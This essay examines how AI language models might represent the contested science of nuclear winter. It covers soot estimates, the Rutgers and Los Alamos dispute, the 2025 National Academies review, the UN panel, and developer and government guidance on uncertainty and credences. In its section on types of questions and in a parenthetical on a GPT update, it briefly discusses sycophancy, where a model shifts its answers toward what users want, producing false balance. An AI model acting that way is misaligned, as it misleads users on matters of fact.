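# How AI systems should represent contested catastrophe science: the case of nuclear winter

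## Nuclear winter and the question put to a language model

Nuclear winter is a severe, years-long global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Scientists have argued since the early 1980s about how likely it is and how bad it would be. Many people now ask a language model, an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) calls these systems a routine first stop for contested science.

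Suppose somebody types: "Would a nuclear war cause a nuclear winter, and how many would die?"

A plain yes is wrong for some wars, because the simulations that show global cooling start from about a hundred urban fires or more, and a war could end after one explosion. The answer also depends on what counts as a nuclear winter. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), a history of the debate, reports that early findings on a war between India and Pakistan pointed to harmful cooling that fell short of a nuclear winter. Two people could therefore accept the same temperatures and still disagree about whether a war would cause a nuclear winter.

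A plain no is a worse answer, because the best-known study to find almost no cooling, from Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2018, modeled a regional war with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, not a war between the United States and Russia.

"Experts disagree" is true but tells the user almost nothing. As Ross notes, published studies largely agree that a great mass of smoke high in the atmosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about whether that much smoke would get there. A user who hears only that experts disagree could reasonably conclude that the whole idea is discredited, or that it is as likely to be wrong as right. The phrase also leaves out half of what the user wanted to know. Blast, burns and radiation would kill people in any nuclear war, with or without a winter, and published estimates of deaths in different war scenarios range from tens of millions to more than five billion.

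### From weapons to famine

To do better, a model has to know the chain of events that connects a war to a famine. The fullest account is in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by a committee of the body that advises the US government on science. In outline the chain runs like this:

1. Governments fire some number of weapons at some set of targets. Targets matter as well as numbers, because a city holds far more to burn than a missile field does.
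2. The heat flash ignites material kilometres away, and the blast wave breaks buildings open and starts further fires. Where the fuel load (the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area) is high enough and the weather allows, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in its own winds from all sides and sends up a strong column of smoke.
3. The smoke contains soot, also called black carbon, the dark part that absorbs sunlight. Researchers count it in teragrams (Tg). One teragram is a million metric tonnes.
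4. Some of the soot rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, it can stay for years, and sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher still.
5. Soot in the stratosphere dims the sunlight at the ground. Land cools fast and oceans slowly, rainfall patterns shift, and damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light once the smoke thins.
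6. Crops fail or yield less.
7. People starve, in numbers that depend on food stocks, trade and what governments do.

Uncertainty at one step carries over into the next. The National Academies committee wrote that the overall uncertainty always increases along the way, but it also noted that the dimming can level off once the smoke is thick enough, after which an error in the amount of soot matters less. The claim is therefore slightly too strong as a general rule, but it holds for famine estimates, because the death toll is estimated last and depends on every earlier guess.

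Many studies skip the early steps and start from an assumed amount of soot in the stratosphere, most often 5 Tg for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 Tg for one between the United States and Russia. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, used existing simulations of both cases to calculate the effect on skin cancer. With 5 Tg of soot, ozone loss led to as many as 75,000 extra skin-cancer deaths over the following century. With 150 Tg, smoke shaded the ground for years, and skin-cancer deaths fell by up to 17,000. (The calculation uses the whole population of the year 2000 and does not subtract deaths from the war or the famine.) Neither figure is evidence about whether a real war would put 5 or 150 Tg into the stratosphere. A language model that quotes such results without stating the assumed amount of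 soot presents an assumption as a prediction.

### Forty years of research

Paul Crutzen and John Birks opened the subject in 1982 with an article in the journal *Ambio* on the smoke from fires after a nuclear war. They estimated that 200 to 400 Tg of airborne particles would spread over half of the Northern Hemisphere, enough to cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of 2 to 150. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the *Science* paper that gave nuclear winter its name. They added smoke from burning cities. In their baseline scenario, fires from a war of 5,000 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) produced about 225 Tg of smoke, and temperatures in the northern continents fell to about −23 °C.

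The 225 Tg figure counts all smoke, of which only 30 per cent, or roughly 68 Tg, was black carbon (soot), according to the National Academies committee. The 5 and 150 Tg figures in recent papers count only soot, so comparing them directly with 225 Tg is misleading.

Official reviews soon followed. In 1985 the US National Research Council assumed a baseline war of 6,500 megatons and 180 Tg of smoke, with a range of 20 to 650 Tg across its scenarios, and estimated a cooling of 10 to 20 °C within the first few weeks. An international scientific committee published two volumes in 1986, one on the physics and the other on crops and ecosystems, and the United Nations issued its own study in 1988. According to Ross, the reviews of that decade softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the general idea that a superpower war would cool the planet catastrophically.

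The political debate over nuclear winter was bitter. Sagan argued that the climate effects of a first strike would harm the attacker even if the strike succeeded. Edward Teller, the nuclear physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called Sagan a propagandist. In his scientific argument, Teller did not directly deny the cooling, but said that too much was uncertain for anyone to know. After the Cold War ended and arsenals shrank, most scientists worked on other subjects for almost two decades.

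Research revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues modeled a much smaller war in which each side detonated fifty 15-kiloton bombs over crowded cities. In their climate simulation, 5 Tg of soot caused a peak global average cooling of 1.25 °C and reduced rain and snow by about a tenth, with effects lasting roughly ten years. Several of the same scientists also revisited the war between the United States and Russia and found that even the two countries' reduced arsenals could produce cooling on the scale of the last ice age.

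Robock, Toon, Lili Xia and their many co-authors at universities and civilian agencies can be called the Rutgers group, after the university where Robock and Xia work. The group has not changed its position. Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) describes a UN side event where Robock told diplomats that starvation after a nuclear war could kill most of humanity, and that even a regional war could change the climate more than anything in recorded history.

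The main challenge came from Los Alamos, where Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires of a comparable regional war in detail in 2018. In their model, most of the soot stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. About 0.2 Tg rose higher, and the effect on temperature, sunlight and rainfall was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. In 2020 a team at Livermore simulated the same regional war with different tools. Ross places both laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, on one side of an institutional divide. When assessing the evidence, it is better to consider the two groups separately, because teams using different tools can make independent errors.

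### What the National Academies committee did and did not do

Partly because of these contradictions, Congress used its defence act for fiscal year 2021 to order a new review. The law directed the National Nuclear Security Administration, which both weapons laboratories belong to, to commission the review from the National Academies. The committee heard speakers from all three groups, including Robock, Toon and Reisner, and its report came out on 25 June 2025.

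The committee was to study wars ranging from small regional exchanges to conflicts between major powers, and their effects over weeks to decades. The first phase, open only to members with security clearances, dealt with how analysts estimate the material that nuclear explosions send into the air. The second phase was public and covered what researchers understand about every step in the causal chain, which tools they have for simulating it, and where those tools fall short.

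The committee also drew up four war scenarios for future modellers to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, but gave no temperature or death toll for any of them. It ran no models of its own, and the National Academies introduction states that the committee did not connect any of its scenarios to environmental or social outcomes. It left out the direct effects of radiation and fallout, as its instructions required. According to Ross, it also largely avoided judging which of the conflicting studies were more credible.

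A language model that cites this committee for a number of degrees or deaths has therefore made the number up. A model could also easily make the opposite mistake of presenting the report's many "key uncertainties" as a finding that the danger is small. The committee expected serious harm to climate, ecosystems and food but could not say how serious, and it concluded that scientists had done too little modelling and testing of their models against one another. It recommended organised comparisons in which different teams run the same cases, as climate scientists have done for decades.

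A second official review is under way. On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the panel's mandate includes the radiological effects that the American committee left aside. The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts, and the panel first met in September 2025. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told diplomats that one working group would study the physical effects, another the direct impacts on people, ecosystems and farming, and a third the economic and social consequences. Cetto (2025) explained in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* that the panel must also determine where scientists agree and where they need more research.

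The panel's final report is due in 2027. The panel had twenty members by April 2026, according to *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (Nakamitsu, 2026), a speech by the UN's disarmament chief. Pugwash's notice of 3 November 2026, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), still refers to the assessment as continuing work. Until the report appears, a model can tell users that the panel exists and when to expect its findings, but should not guess what they will be. Masao Tomonaga, a panel member and physician who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at the first meeting that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", as The Japan Times reported, which is a stronger claim than Robock makes in his own summary.

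### Three kinds of question

Research on how language models handle disputed science has mostly used disputes unlike the one over nuclear winter. Cheon tested models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, where specialists settled the main question long ago and dissent comes from the fringe. A good answer on these topics states the finding and corrects the myth. A model can fail through false balance, presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence is not equal. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want, can lead to false balance.

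In other fields, the specialists themselves disagree. Physicists have known since the 1980s that some materials carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, but they still disagree about why. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes an attempt to map that literature with language models. In the resulting map, support for the rival explanations differed between families of materials and shifted over the years as new materials and techniques arrived. An explanation that dominated early on gave way to several competing ones. A model asked for "the consensus" in such a field should therefore say which explanation has support, for which material, and as of when, rather than pick a winner.

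Some questions are still unanswered. The National Academies committee listed many, including how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, whether firefighters could do anything useful after a nuclear explosion, how much of the rising soot would be removed by rain, and how people and markets would behave afterwards. Most of these questions don't have two camps for a model to balance. The model should say that the answer is unknown, give whatever limits the evidence sets, and not supply a figure merely because the user asked for one.

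The question about nuclear winter mixes nearly settled science, expert disagreement and ignorance. It is close to settled that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the surface. The committee judged that scientists can simulate the climate system fairly well, though the depth and length of the cooling still vary between studies. Specialists disagree about how much soot a burning city would send that high. Nobody knows which weapons a government would fire or whether countries would keep selling each other grain. These categories overlap, since the disagreement about soot can persist partly because nobody has good data on how much burnable material modern cities contain.

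Misclassifying the question can lead a model to mislead users. A model that has learned to hold firm against climate change deniers may treat a user who cites the Los Alamos study as another denier, even though the study comes from a peer of the other research groups. A model that treats everything about nuclear winter as open will present the fact that soot absorbs sunlight as an opinion.

When specialists disagree, a model can still give a credence, which is a degree of belief stated as a probability, such as 70 per cent. The credence must be in a definite claim. "If 5 Tg of soot reached the stratosphere, the planet would cool by at least 1 °C" is a different claim from "a war between India and Pakistan would cool the planet by at least 1 °C", which also depends on the disputed step of how much soot the war would send up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gave the first claim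 90 per cent and put the chance of such a war sending up that much soot at 40 per cent. Its credence in the second claim would then be 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent, plus a little for cooling caused by less soot. The two claims can sound like answers to the same question, so the model could honestly answer 90 or about 36 per cent depending on which one it had in mind.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70 per cent chance of being true, about 70 per cent of them are. Nobody can check this directly for nuclear winter, because no war has burned a hundred cities with nuclear weapons. Evidence that a language model is well calibrated has to come from questions that observation can settle, such as how high the smoke of a large wildfire rises and how long it stays there.

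## What developers and governments ask of a model's answer

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers of language models, have each published a long document on how their models should answer. OpenAI's Model Spec first came out on 8 May 2024 and reached its eighth edition on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) on 21 January 2026. It describes the values and character that the company wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training.

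The US government sets requirements for language models as a buyer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". On 11 December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-26-04, on how agencies should put those principles into contracts. Neither document governs the answers chatbots give the public, although a vendor may well sell the same model to agencies and the public.

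Anyone who judges an answer by the Model Spec should name the edition. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the last two. The August edition had a chapter called "Seek the truth together". In October OpenAI rebuilt the document around five values, including "Be honest and transparent". OpenAI also gives every rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a top-level rule during a conversation, but a bottom-level rule stops applying when the context makes clear that the user wants something else.

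Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document. The texts are therefore better evidence of what a developer will acknowledge as a fault than of how its model will behave.

### What the texts settle

Under the October Spec, a user who calls nuclear winter a Cold War hoax and wants the model to agree should get the same science as a disarmament campaigner who wants to hear that everybody would die. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default and may argue for one side if a user or developer explicitly asks, but it should not guess at a preferred side from what it thinks people want to hear. A debating student who asks for the best case for the Los Alamos result can therefore have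 it, while the user who called nuclear winter a hoax should not get a one-sided case because he did not ask for one.

(On the day the new Spec came out, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 in its chat product to flatter less. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the notice, which covers free and low-cost accounts and leaves the main model on the Plus and Pro plans as it was.)

The texts also help with loaded questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its August edition clarified how a model should handle "false or unsupported premises", and the two kinds call for different replies here. The question "Since Los Alamos disproved nuclear winter, why do people still worry?" rests on a false premise, because the 2018 study modeled only a regional war. The premise is unsupported in "Since five billion people will starve, why does anyone keep these weapons?" Five billion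 is a published estimate for a particular large war, so a model would be wrong to call the figure false, but the user has treated it as a forecast for any war.

OpenAI and Anthropic also rule out exaggerating the famine to build support for disarmament. OpenAI does so in general terms. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Anthropic does so through its rule on honesty. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to tell even white lies, partly because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them "both about themselves and about the world" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). The same rule forbids playing the famine down to make nuclear deterrence look more tolerable.

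The three texts nearly agree on uncertainty. OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about their uncertainty. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Trump's order requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". For nuclear winter, data on how much material could burn in modern cities are incomplete, and simulations of rising soot contradict one another. Answering "Would a nuclear war cause a nuclear winter?" with a bare yes or no therefore fails all three standards.

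### Where the texts run out

An answer that said only "experts disagree" would meet at least one of these requirements. It acknowledges uncertainty, which is all the executive order requires. The order doesn't specify how much uncertainty to report, about which step, or whether to attach a number. The budget office's memorandum doesn't either. It mostly requires agencies to obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way for them to send feedback. It provides no way to judge which of two answers about soot is better.

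That was partly deliberate. Under the order, the budget office had to avoid being too prescriptive and make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems. A government analyst studying nuclear war could therefore be using a model that the truth-seeking principle does not cover.

OpenAI's first Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is sensible when the right answer is known. But research groups disagree about how much cooling would follow a regional nuclear war, so a grader who applied the ranking would first have to decide privately which group was right.

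Worked examples could help more than principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Nuclear winter would have made a good difficult case because two of OpenAI's requests conflict. GPT should strengthen people's ability to understand and judge for themselves, but it should also not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, as 日本時事新聞 reports. A novelist who needs a plausible death toll does not want a lecture on soot, yet a toll given without the assumed war and amount of soot would mislead her. Stating those assumptions in one sentence is probably the right compromise, though that is a judgment the Spec does not dictate.

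Anthropic's text comes closest to addressing the problem of official reviews. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh evidence for itself even where the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This covers cases where a review has taken a position and the evidence supports a different conclusion, but not the National Academies committee's report, which gives no figure for temperature or deaths.

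The same constitution also tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people, and to offer balanced information where informed people disagree over values or ambiguous evidence, while avoiding false balance. If Claude thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a regional war would cause a degree of cooling, should it volunteer that estimate?

The better reading is that a model may give its own probability about soot. Most of the reticence in these documents concerns politics and morals, where stating a view can amount to recruiting for a side. Such a probability is an estimate of a fact, and a model that withholds it tells the user less than it could. OpenAI's worry about "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" is about a model choosing which instructions to obey, and doesn't apply to scientific claims. But Anthropic's constitution includes ambiguous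 evidence among the reasons for reticence, and the evidence on how high soot rises is ambiguous, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the model should withhold its estimate.

### Three policies

The texts leave open whether a model should report the experts' positions without weighing them, defer to the most authoritative review, or state its own credence with reasons. A developer that wants its model to behave consistently has to choose among these.

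The case for reporting positions only starts from competence. The people who disagree about soot have spent careers on fire and climate models, and a system that has read their papers has not thereby acquired a vote. Reporting also leaves the judgment with the user, in the spirit of the October Spec. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment" for people's. (OpenAI was writing about what people want and what society should choose, so the warning carries over to scientific estimates only by analogy.)

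Even a list of positions depends on judgments. Someone has to decide whether to list the Livermore study separately from the Los Alamos study, and whether to include a retired physicist who calls the whole subject propaganda. Two positions listed side by side look equally well supported, even when the model has good reason to think they aren't. The user is usually less able than the model to weigh a plume simulation against a climate simulation. If the model leaves the judgment to her to be respectful, she may go with whichever position she read last.

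Deferring to an expert review avoids some of these problems. A committee such as the National Academies' hears the rival groups in person, argues over drafts, and publishes the result under its own name. Users can look up the review and check that the model reported it properly. Every user gets the same answer, however they phrase the question, and the model has an outside reference to rely on when a user might otherwise persuade it to change its answer. If the review turns out to be wrong, a known body can correct it.

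But someone must choose which review to anchor the model's answers to. When the UN panel reports in 2027, there will be two official reviews of the effects of nuclear war, and if they differ, a rule of deferring to "the most authoritative" one will not settle which to use. Reviews also cover only the questions their sponsors set. The American committee's review omitted fallout, and a model that deferred to it would omit fallout too, without any scientific reason. Reviews go out of date as well, and a model whose answers change only when a new review is published will leave out a good new experiment for years.

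One reason to give a credence is that people have to act on something. A city planner deciding whether to stock food for a year needs to know whether the chance of a harvest failure after a regional war is nearer 2 per cent or 50, and "the committee identified key uncertainties" doesn't help her. If the model declines to weigh the evidence, she will do it herself, with less evidence. Giving a credence along with the reasons for it also lets a scientist who sees an estimate of 40 per cent point to the reason that is wrong.

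Against this stands the worry about scale. One professor with an eccentric view of soot misleads a lecture hall, and one model with the same view misleads millions of people in the same direction. The effect is easy to put into symbols. Let each of n advisers make an error that averages zero and has variance σ² (the average squared error), and let any two advisers' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error across all of them is

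$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If a thousand advisers each make errors with variance σ², and those errors have a correlation of 0.2 (a figure invented for illustration), the variance of their average error is about 0.2σ². If one model advises everybody, the variance is σ², five times as much. The ratio would be a thousand if the advisers' errors were independent, but human advisers read the same few papers and so share many of their mistakes. A model would still need to be a good deal more accurate than a typical adviser to make up for the fivefold increase. A slower danger is that journalists repeat the model's figure of 40 per cent, later models train on the articles, and the figure then appears to have independent support.

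This objection applies to every policy, however, so it is weaker than it seems. A model that omits one research group, or defers to the wrong review, also repeats its mistake to millions of people. Of the three policies, giving a credence at least makes the mistake easy to see. A developer could reduce the danger further by publishing the model's credences on contested questions, with dates and reasons, so that specialists could challenge them before the public absorbed them.

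### A question the review left unanswered

One of the committee's scenarios is a war with 150 warheads. A user might ask how likely such a war would be to cool the planet by at least 1 °C.

A model that only reports positions can cite the cooling that Toon and Robock's team found in 2007 for a regional war and the near absence of cooling in the Los Alamos simulation. But neither team simulated the committee's 150-warhead scenario or gave a probability, so these results don't supply the chance in a hundred that the user asked for. A reply that explains this is honest but incomplete. If the model applies the results to the committee's scenario without saying so, it has begun to make its own estimate while claiming not to.

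A deferential model can offer even less, because it can accurately report only that the committee gave no figure. If the committee had tried to estimate the cooling and concluded that nobody could, that would be strong evidence against offering any figure. But the committee ran no models, so the lack of a figure is only weak evidence about whether an estimate is possible. The committee did complain that scientists have done too little modelling and testing, which counts against giving a confident figure.

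The model that gives its own credence can answer with a range. Suppose it keeps the invented 90 per cent for a degree of cooling from 5 Tg of soot, but can only put the chance of this war sending up that much soot at between 20 and 60 per cent. Multiplying gives roughly 18 to 54 per cent. Some users will find such a wide range unsatisfying, but it rules out "practically certain" and "practically impossible", and users can see that nearly all the width comes from uncertainty about the soot.

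On this question, giving a credence is better than the other two policies, provided that the model first reports what those policies would have it report. It should say that the committee gave no figure, describe what the rival groups found and for which war, and only then offer a range labelled as its own estimate. None of the three published texts forbids or requires this sequence. If the model cannot give reasons for its range, or if the range changes when the user rephrases the question, it should leave out the number and describe only the positions.

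## Finding the step at which the experts disagree

A user who hears that experts disagree about nuclear winter can fairly ask what they disagree about. To find out, a language model can split the question into steps, from the choice of targets to the cooling, and check at each step whether two research groups would get the same output from the same input. Groups that reach opposite conclusions may still agree on most of the steps.

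The Rutgers, Los Alamos and Livermore groups all simulated a war in which India and Pakistan exchange a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, which makes it a suitable case for finding the step at which they disagree. The Rutgers figure for soot high in the atmosphere is 5 Tg, 25 times the Los Alamos figure of 0.2 Tg.

In their 2018 paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos also ran the climate simulation with 5 Tg of soot, placed between about 9 and 13 kilometres up, instead of their own figure. Temperature and rainfall changed about as much as in the Rutgers papers, so the disagreement is about an earlier step, between the bomb exploding and the soot reaching the upper atmosphere.

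### Targets and weapons

The Los Alamos and Rutgers groups don't disagree at the first link, since Los Alamos took its scenario from Rutgers. But they agree only on what to simulate. A real war could look quite different, and some of the usual corrections to the scenario would increase the predicted effects while others would reduce them.

The National Academies committee thinks that some earlier studies overestimated how many weapons would be used by assuming that each side would fire its whole arsenal. The committee considers about half more plausible, because some warheads are in reserve or inactive and a government would keep others to defend itself against third countries. It also expects military planners to favour targets outside cities, where there is less to burn. The committee used this one-half figure in its own scenarios, but warned that the real number of warheads in any of them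 could be considerably lower or higher.

But arsenals in South Asia have grown. Hess (2020), a retired meteorologist, compares the Rutgers and Los Alamos work in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* and reports that the two countries could have 400 to 500 weapons between them by 2025. In 2019, the Rutgers group simulated a war with 250 weapons and got 16 to 36 Tg of soot. Since 250 is half of 500, even this much larger war is compatible with the committee's rule.

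Reisner has also quantified this link, estimating that an attacker would have to hit at least 50 to 100 cities in a region to affect the climate significantly. He therefore does not rule out serious effects from a war that large.

### How much soot the fires make

In its chapter on fire, the National Academies committee breaks the emissions from a burning city into four factors:

$$E = A \times F \times C \times f$$

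Here E is the mass of soot, A the area that burns, F the fuel load, C the share of that fuel that burns, and f the emission factor, the mass of soot per unit mass of burned fuel. The factors multiply, so a tenfold error in any one causes a tenfold error in the estimated mass of soot.

Brian Toon and his colleagues in the Rutgers group filled in the factors from historical fires and population data. They assumed each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, or 1,300 for the whole war. They estimated the fuel from the number of inhabitants, starting from about 11 tonnes per person in rich countries and halving the result for South Asia. They assumed that 1.6 to 2 per cent of the burned mass would become soot, which gave about 6.25 Tg. They then subtracted 20 per cent for soot that rain would wash out of the rising smoke, leaving the familiar 5 Tg.

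At those emission factors, producing 6.25 Tg of soot requires burning roughly 310 to 390 Tg of fuel. Spread over 1,300 square kilometres, that is 24 to 30 g/cm² (the unit most of these papers use; 1 g/cm² is 10 kilograms per square metre). At 5.5 tonnes of fuel per person, this would require about 50,000 people per square kilometre. That density is plausible for the middle of a crowded city, but the figure per person is uncertain. The committee reports that it ranges from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes within Washington, DC, depending on land use.

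Reisner's team simulated the fire instead. Hess explains that Los Alamos, as a nuclear weapons laboratory, was reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target, so the team used a suburb of Atlanta for which it had data on buildings and plants. The fuel load there averaged 0.91 g/cm² over a 10 by 10 kilometre square, but Alan Robock calculated that it was only 0.14 g/cm² in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion, near a country club. The team then counted all the burned fuel as soot, and got about 3.7 Tg for 100 bombs.

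(A different pair of figures also circulates: 3.158 Tg emitted and 0.196 Tg lofted above 12 kilometres. These come from a run of the same simulation in which collapsed buildings smother part of the fire. The 3.7 Tg comes from the run without rubble.)

The two totals, 6.25 and 3.7 Tg, are within a factor of two of each other only because two large differences nearly cancel. The Rutgers group uses more than 20 times as much fuel per unit area, while Los Alamos turns the burned fuel into soot at a rate that no real fire approaches. Reisner's team chose that rate as an upper limit and later estimated that it was 10 to 100 times too high. Correcting for this lowers the Los Alamos total to between 0.04 and 0.37 Tg and raises the ratio between the two totals from less than 2 to between 17 and 170. A language model comparing only the uncorrected totals could easily conclude that the groups agree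 about how much soot the fires make.

Hiroshima offers a rough check. Its firestorm released an estimated 0.02 Tg of soot from a fuel load of about 10 g/cm². The Rutgers figure works out at 0.0625 Tg per bomb, about three times as much soot from about three times as much fuel, which is consistent with Hiroshima. The corrected Los Alamos figure is 0.0004 to 0.004 Tg per bomb, between 5 and 50 times below Hiroshima. A tenfold difference in fuel can explain a fivefold gap, but a fiftyfold gap needs a further reason, such as fires running short of oxygen. The Hiroshima figure is itself an estimate, so this check can't show which group is right.

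On the fuel load for South Asia, Reisner's team argues that cities in India and Pakistan consist mainly of concrete, which doesn't burn. This is a fair point about the walls, but it leaves out the buildings' contents. The committee cites surveys from the early 1990s in Kanpur, a city in northern India. In 35 residential buildings, researchers found an average of 30 kilograms of burnable material per square metre of floor, only about half of it in the permanent structure. In eight office buildings, the total was smaller, and movable contents made up 88 per cent of it.

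These surveys give fuel per square metre of floor, which has to be converted to fuel per square metre of ground for a fire simulation. Suppose that residential buildings like those in Kanpur have three storeys and cover half the ground. The fuel load is then 30 × 3 × 0.5 = 45 kilograms per square metre, or 4.5 g/cm². With eight storeys it would be 12 g/cm². This calculation is crude, uses old data, and ignores shops, warehouses and vehicles, but both results are well above the Los Alamos figure of about 1 g/cm² and well below the 24 to 30 g/cm² that the Rutgers total implies.

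The Atlanta suburb's fuel load is not implausibly low, either. The committee cites an inventory that puts American cities at 1.4 to 2.1 g/cm² when streets and gardens are included, with industrial land at 4.4. Better maps are now appearing, such as *COMBUST* (2025), which estimates the burnable mass of built-up areas across the contiguous United States on a grid, from 1975 to 2020. A similar map of Delhi or Karachi would do more to settle this part of the dispute than another climate simulation.

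### The exchange of 2019

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a critique of the Los Alamos study in 2019. They raised four main objections: the fuel load was too low, the wind was too strong, the simulation left out the heat that forming clouds release, and it stopped too soon. Reisner's team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*.

The objection about fuel matters partly because a firestorm needs a minimum amount of it. The standard criteria, drawn from the mass fires of the Second World War, are that at least 1.3 square kilometres burn, half the buildings are alight at the same time, the fuel load is at least 4 g/cm², and the wind is slower than 3.6 metres per second. The Atlanta suburb had much less fuel than that. Robock and his co-authors argued that Reisner's team had therefore simulated the wrong kind of fire, and that it would be hard to draw conclusions about the climate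 until the team showed that its software could produce a firestorm.

Reisner's team responded with two new runs, one at the firestorm minimum and one far above it. The results below are for 100 bombs, and the figures for soot above 12 kilometres are the amounts after 40 minutes.

| Run | Fuel load (g/cm²) | Soot emitted (Tg) | Soot above 12 km (Tg) | Share above 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with rubble | about 1 | 3.16 | 0.20 | 6.2% |
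| New, no rubble | 4 | 8.45 | 0.46 | 5.5% |
| New, very high fuel | 72 | 23.8 | 1.53 | 6.4% |

In these runs, seventy times as much fuel produces only six or seven times as much soot, because the fire uses up oxygen faster than fresh air can flow in. The Rutgers calculation has no such limit, so doubling the fuel doubles the soot. If Reisner's team is right about oxygen, very high fuel loads matter less than the team's critics think.

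More surprisingly, the last column shows that the share of soot rising above 12 kilometres hardly changed, even in the run with the most fuel. Air in that run rose at nearly 180 metres per second, and the team places the fire clearly in the firestorm range. This goes against the common assumption that the outcome depends entirely on whether a firestorm forms. If the simulation of the plume, the rising column of smoke and hot air, can be trusted, the result also answers the first objection more fully than Robock's side might have expected.

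The objection about wind was a misunderstanding. The critics thought the surface wind was 6 metres per second, but Reisner's team pointed out that it was 2.4, which is below the maximum for a firestorm. A language model can treat this objection as settled.

The simulation covered 40 minutes, but the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours. Reisner's team replied that paper and other fine fuels burn first and quickly, and that this early burning produces most of the soot that can reach great heights. They argued that furniture and timbers would keep smouldering, but with too little heat to lift their smoke very far. This is plausible, but a longer simulation would be better evidence, particularly for a city with a lot of thick timber.

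Reisner's team conceded that their original simulation did not produce a firestorm. They argued that one was unlikely anyway, because the blast would knock down concrete buildings and the rubble would smother fires near the centre, leaving a ring of fire around the centre. The committee lists the burning of rubble as an open question. It points out that blast can put out flames but leave smouldering material that later starts larger fires. The simulation also omitted fires started by broken gas lines, which occurred at Hiroshima.

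That leaves the objection about clouds, where the reply gave the most ground. Reisner's team agreed that the matter needed more research.

### Water in the plume

The Los Alamos simulation used a dry atmosphere. In ordinary air, water vapour rises with the smoke, cools, and condenses into cloud droplets, releasing latent heat that makes the plume more buoyant and carries it higher. But clouds also produce rain, which removes soot. Reisner's team therefore argued that adding water could either raise or lower the amount of soot reaching the stratosphere, and that rain might remove more than the 20 per cent the Rutgers group assumes.

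In 2022 two atmospheric scientists at Berkeley calculated how far a dry plume can rise. Rising dry air expands and cools by about 10 °C per kilometre, while the surrounding air gets colder by only about 6 °C per kilometre. The plume therefore loses about 4 °C of its extra warmth per kilometre and stops rising when none is left. To get from 1 kilometre to the bottom of the tropical stratosphere, at about 15 kilometres, it must start some 4 × 14 = 56 °C warmer than its surroundings, which the scientists rounded to 60 °C.

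That figure assumes that the plume doesn't mix with the cold air around it. Real plumes do mix, and this affects narrow ones most. With mixing, the plume from a fire 10 kilometres in radius must start about 66 °C warmer than the surrounding air, and the plume from a fire 1 kilometre in radius must start about 300 °C warmer. In the simulated city fires, plumes at a height of 1 kilometre were typically 20 to 30 °C warmer than the surrounding air, and in the most favourable case, a very large and very intense fire, the difference was about 32 °C. A dry plume therefore has, at best, about half the extra warmth it needs.

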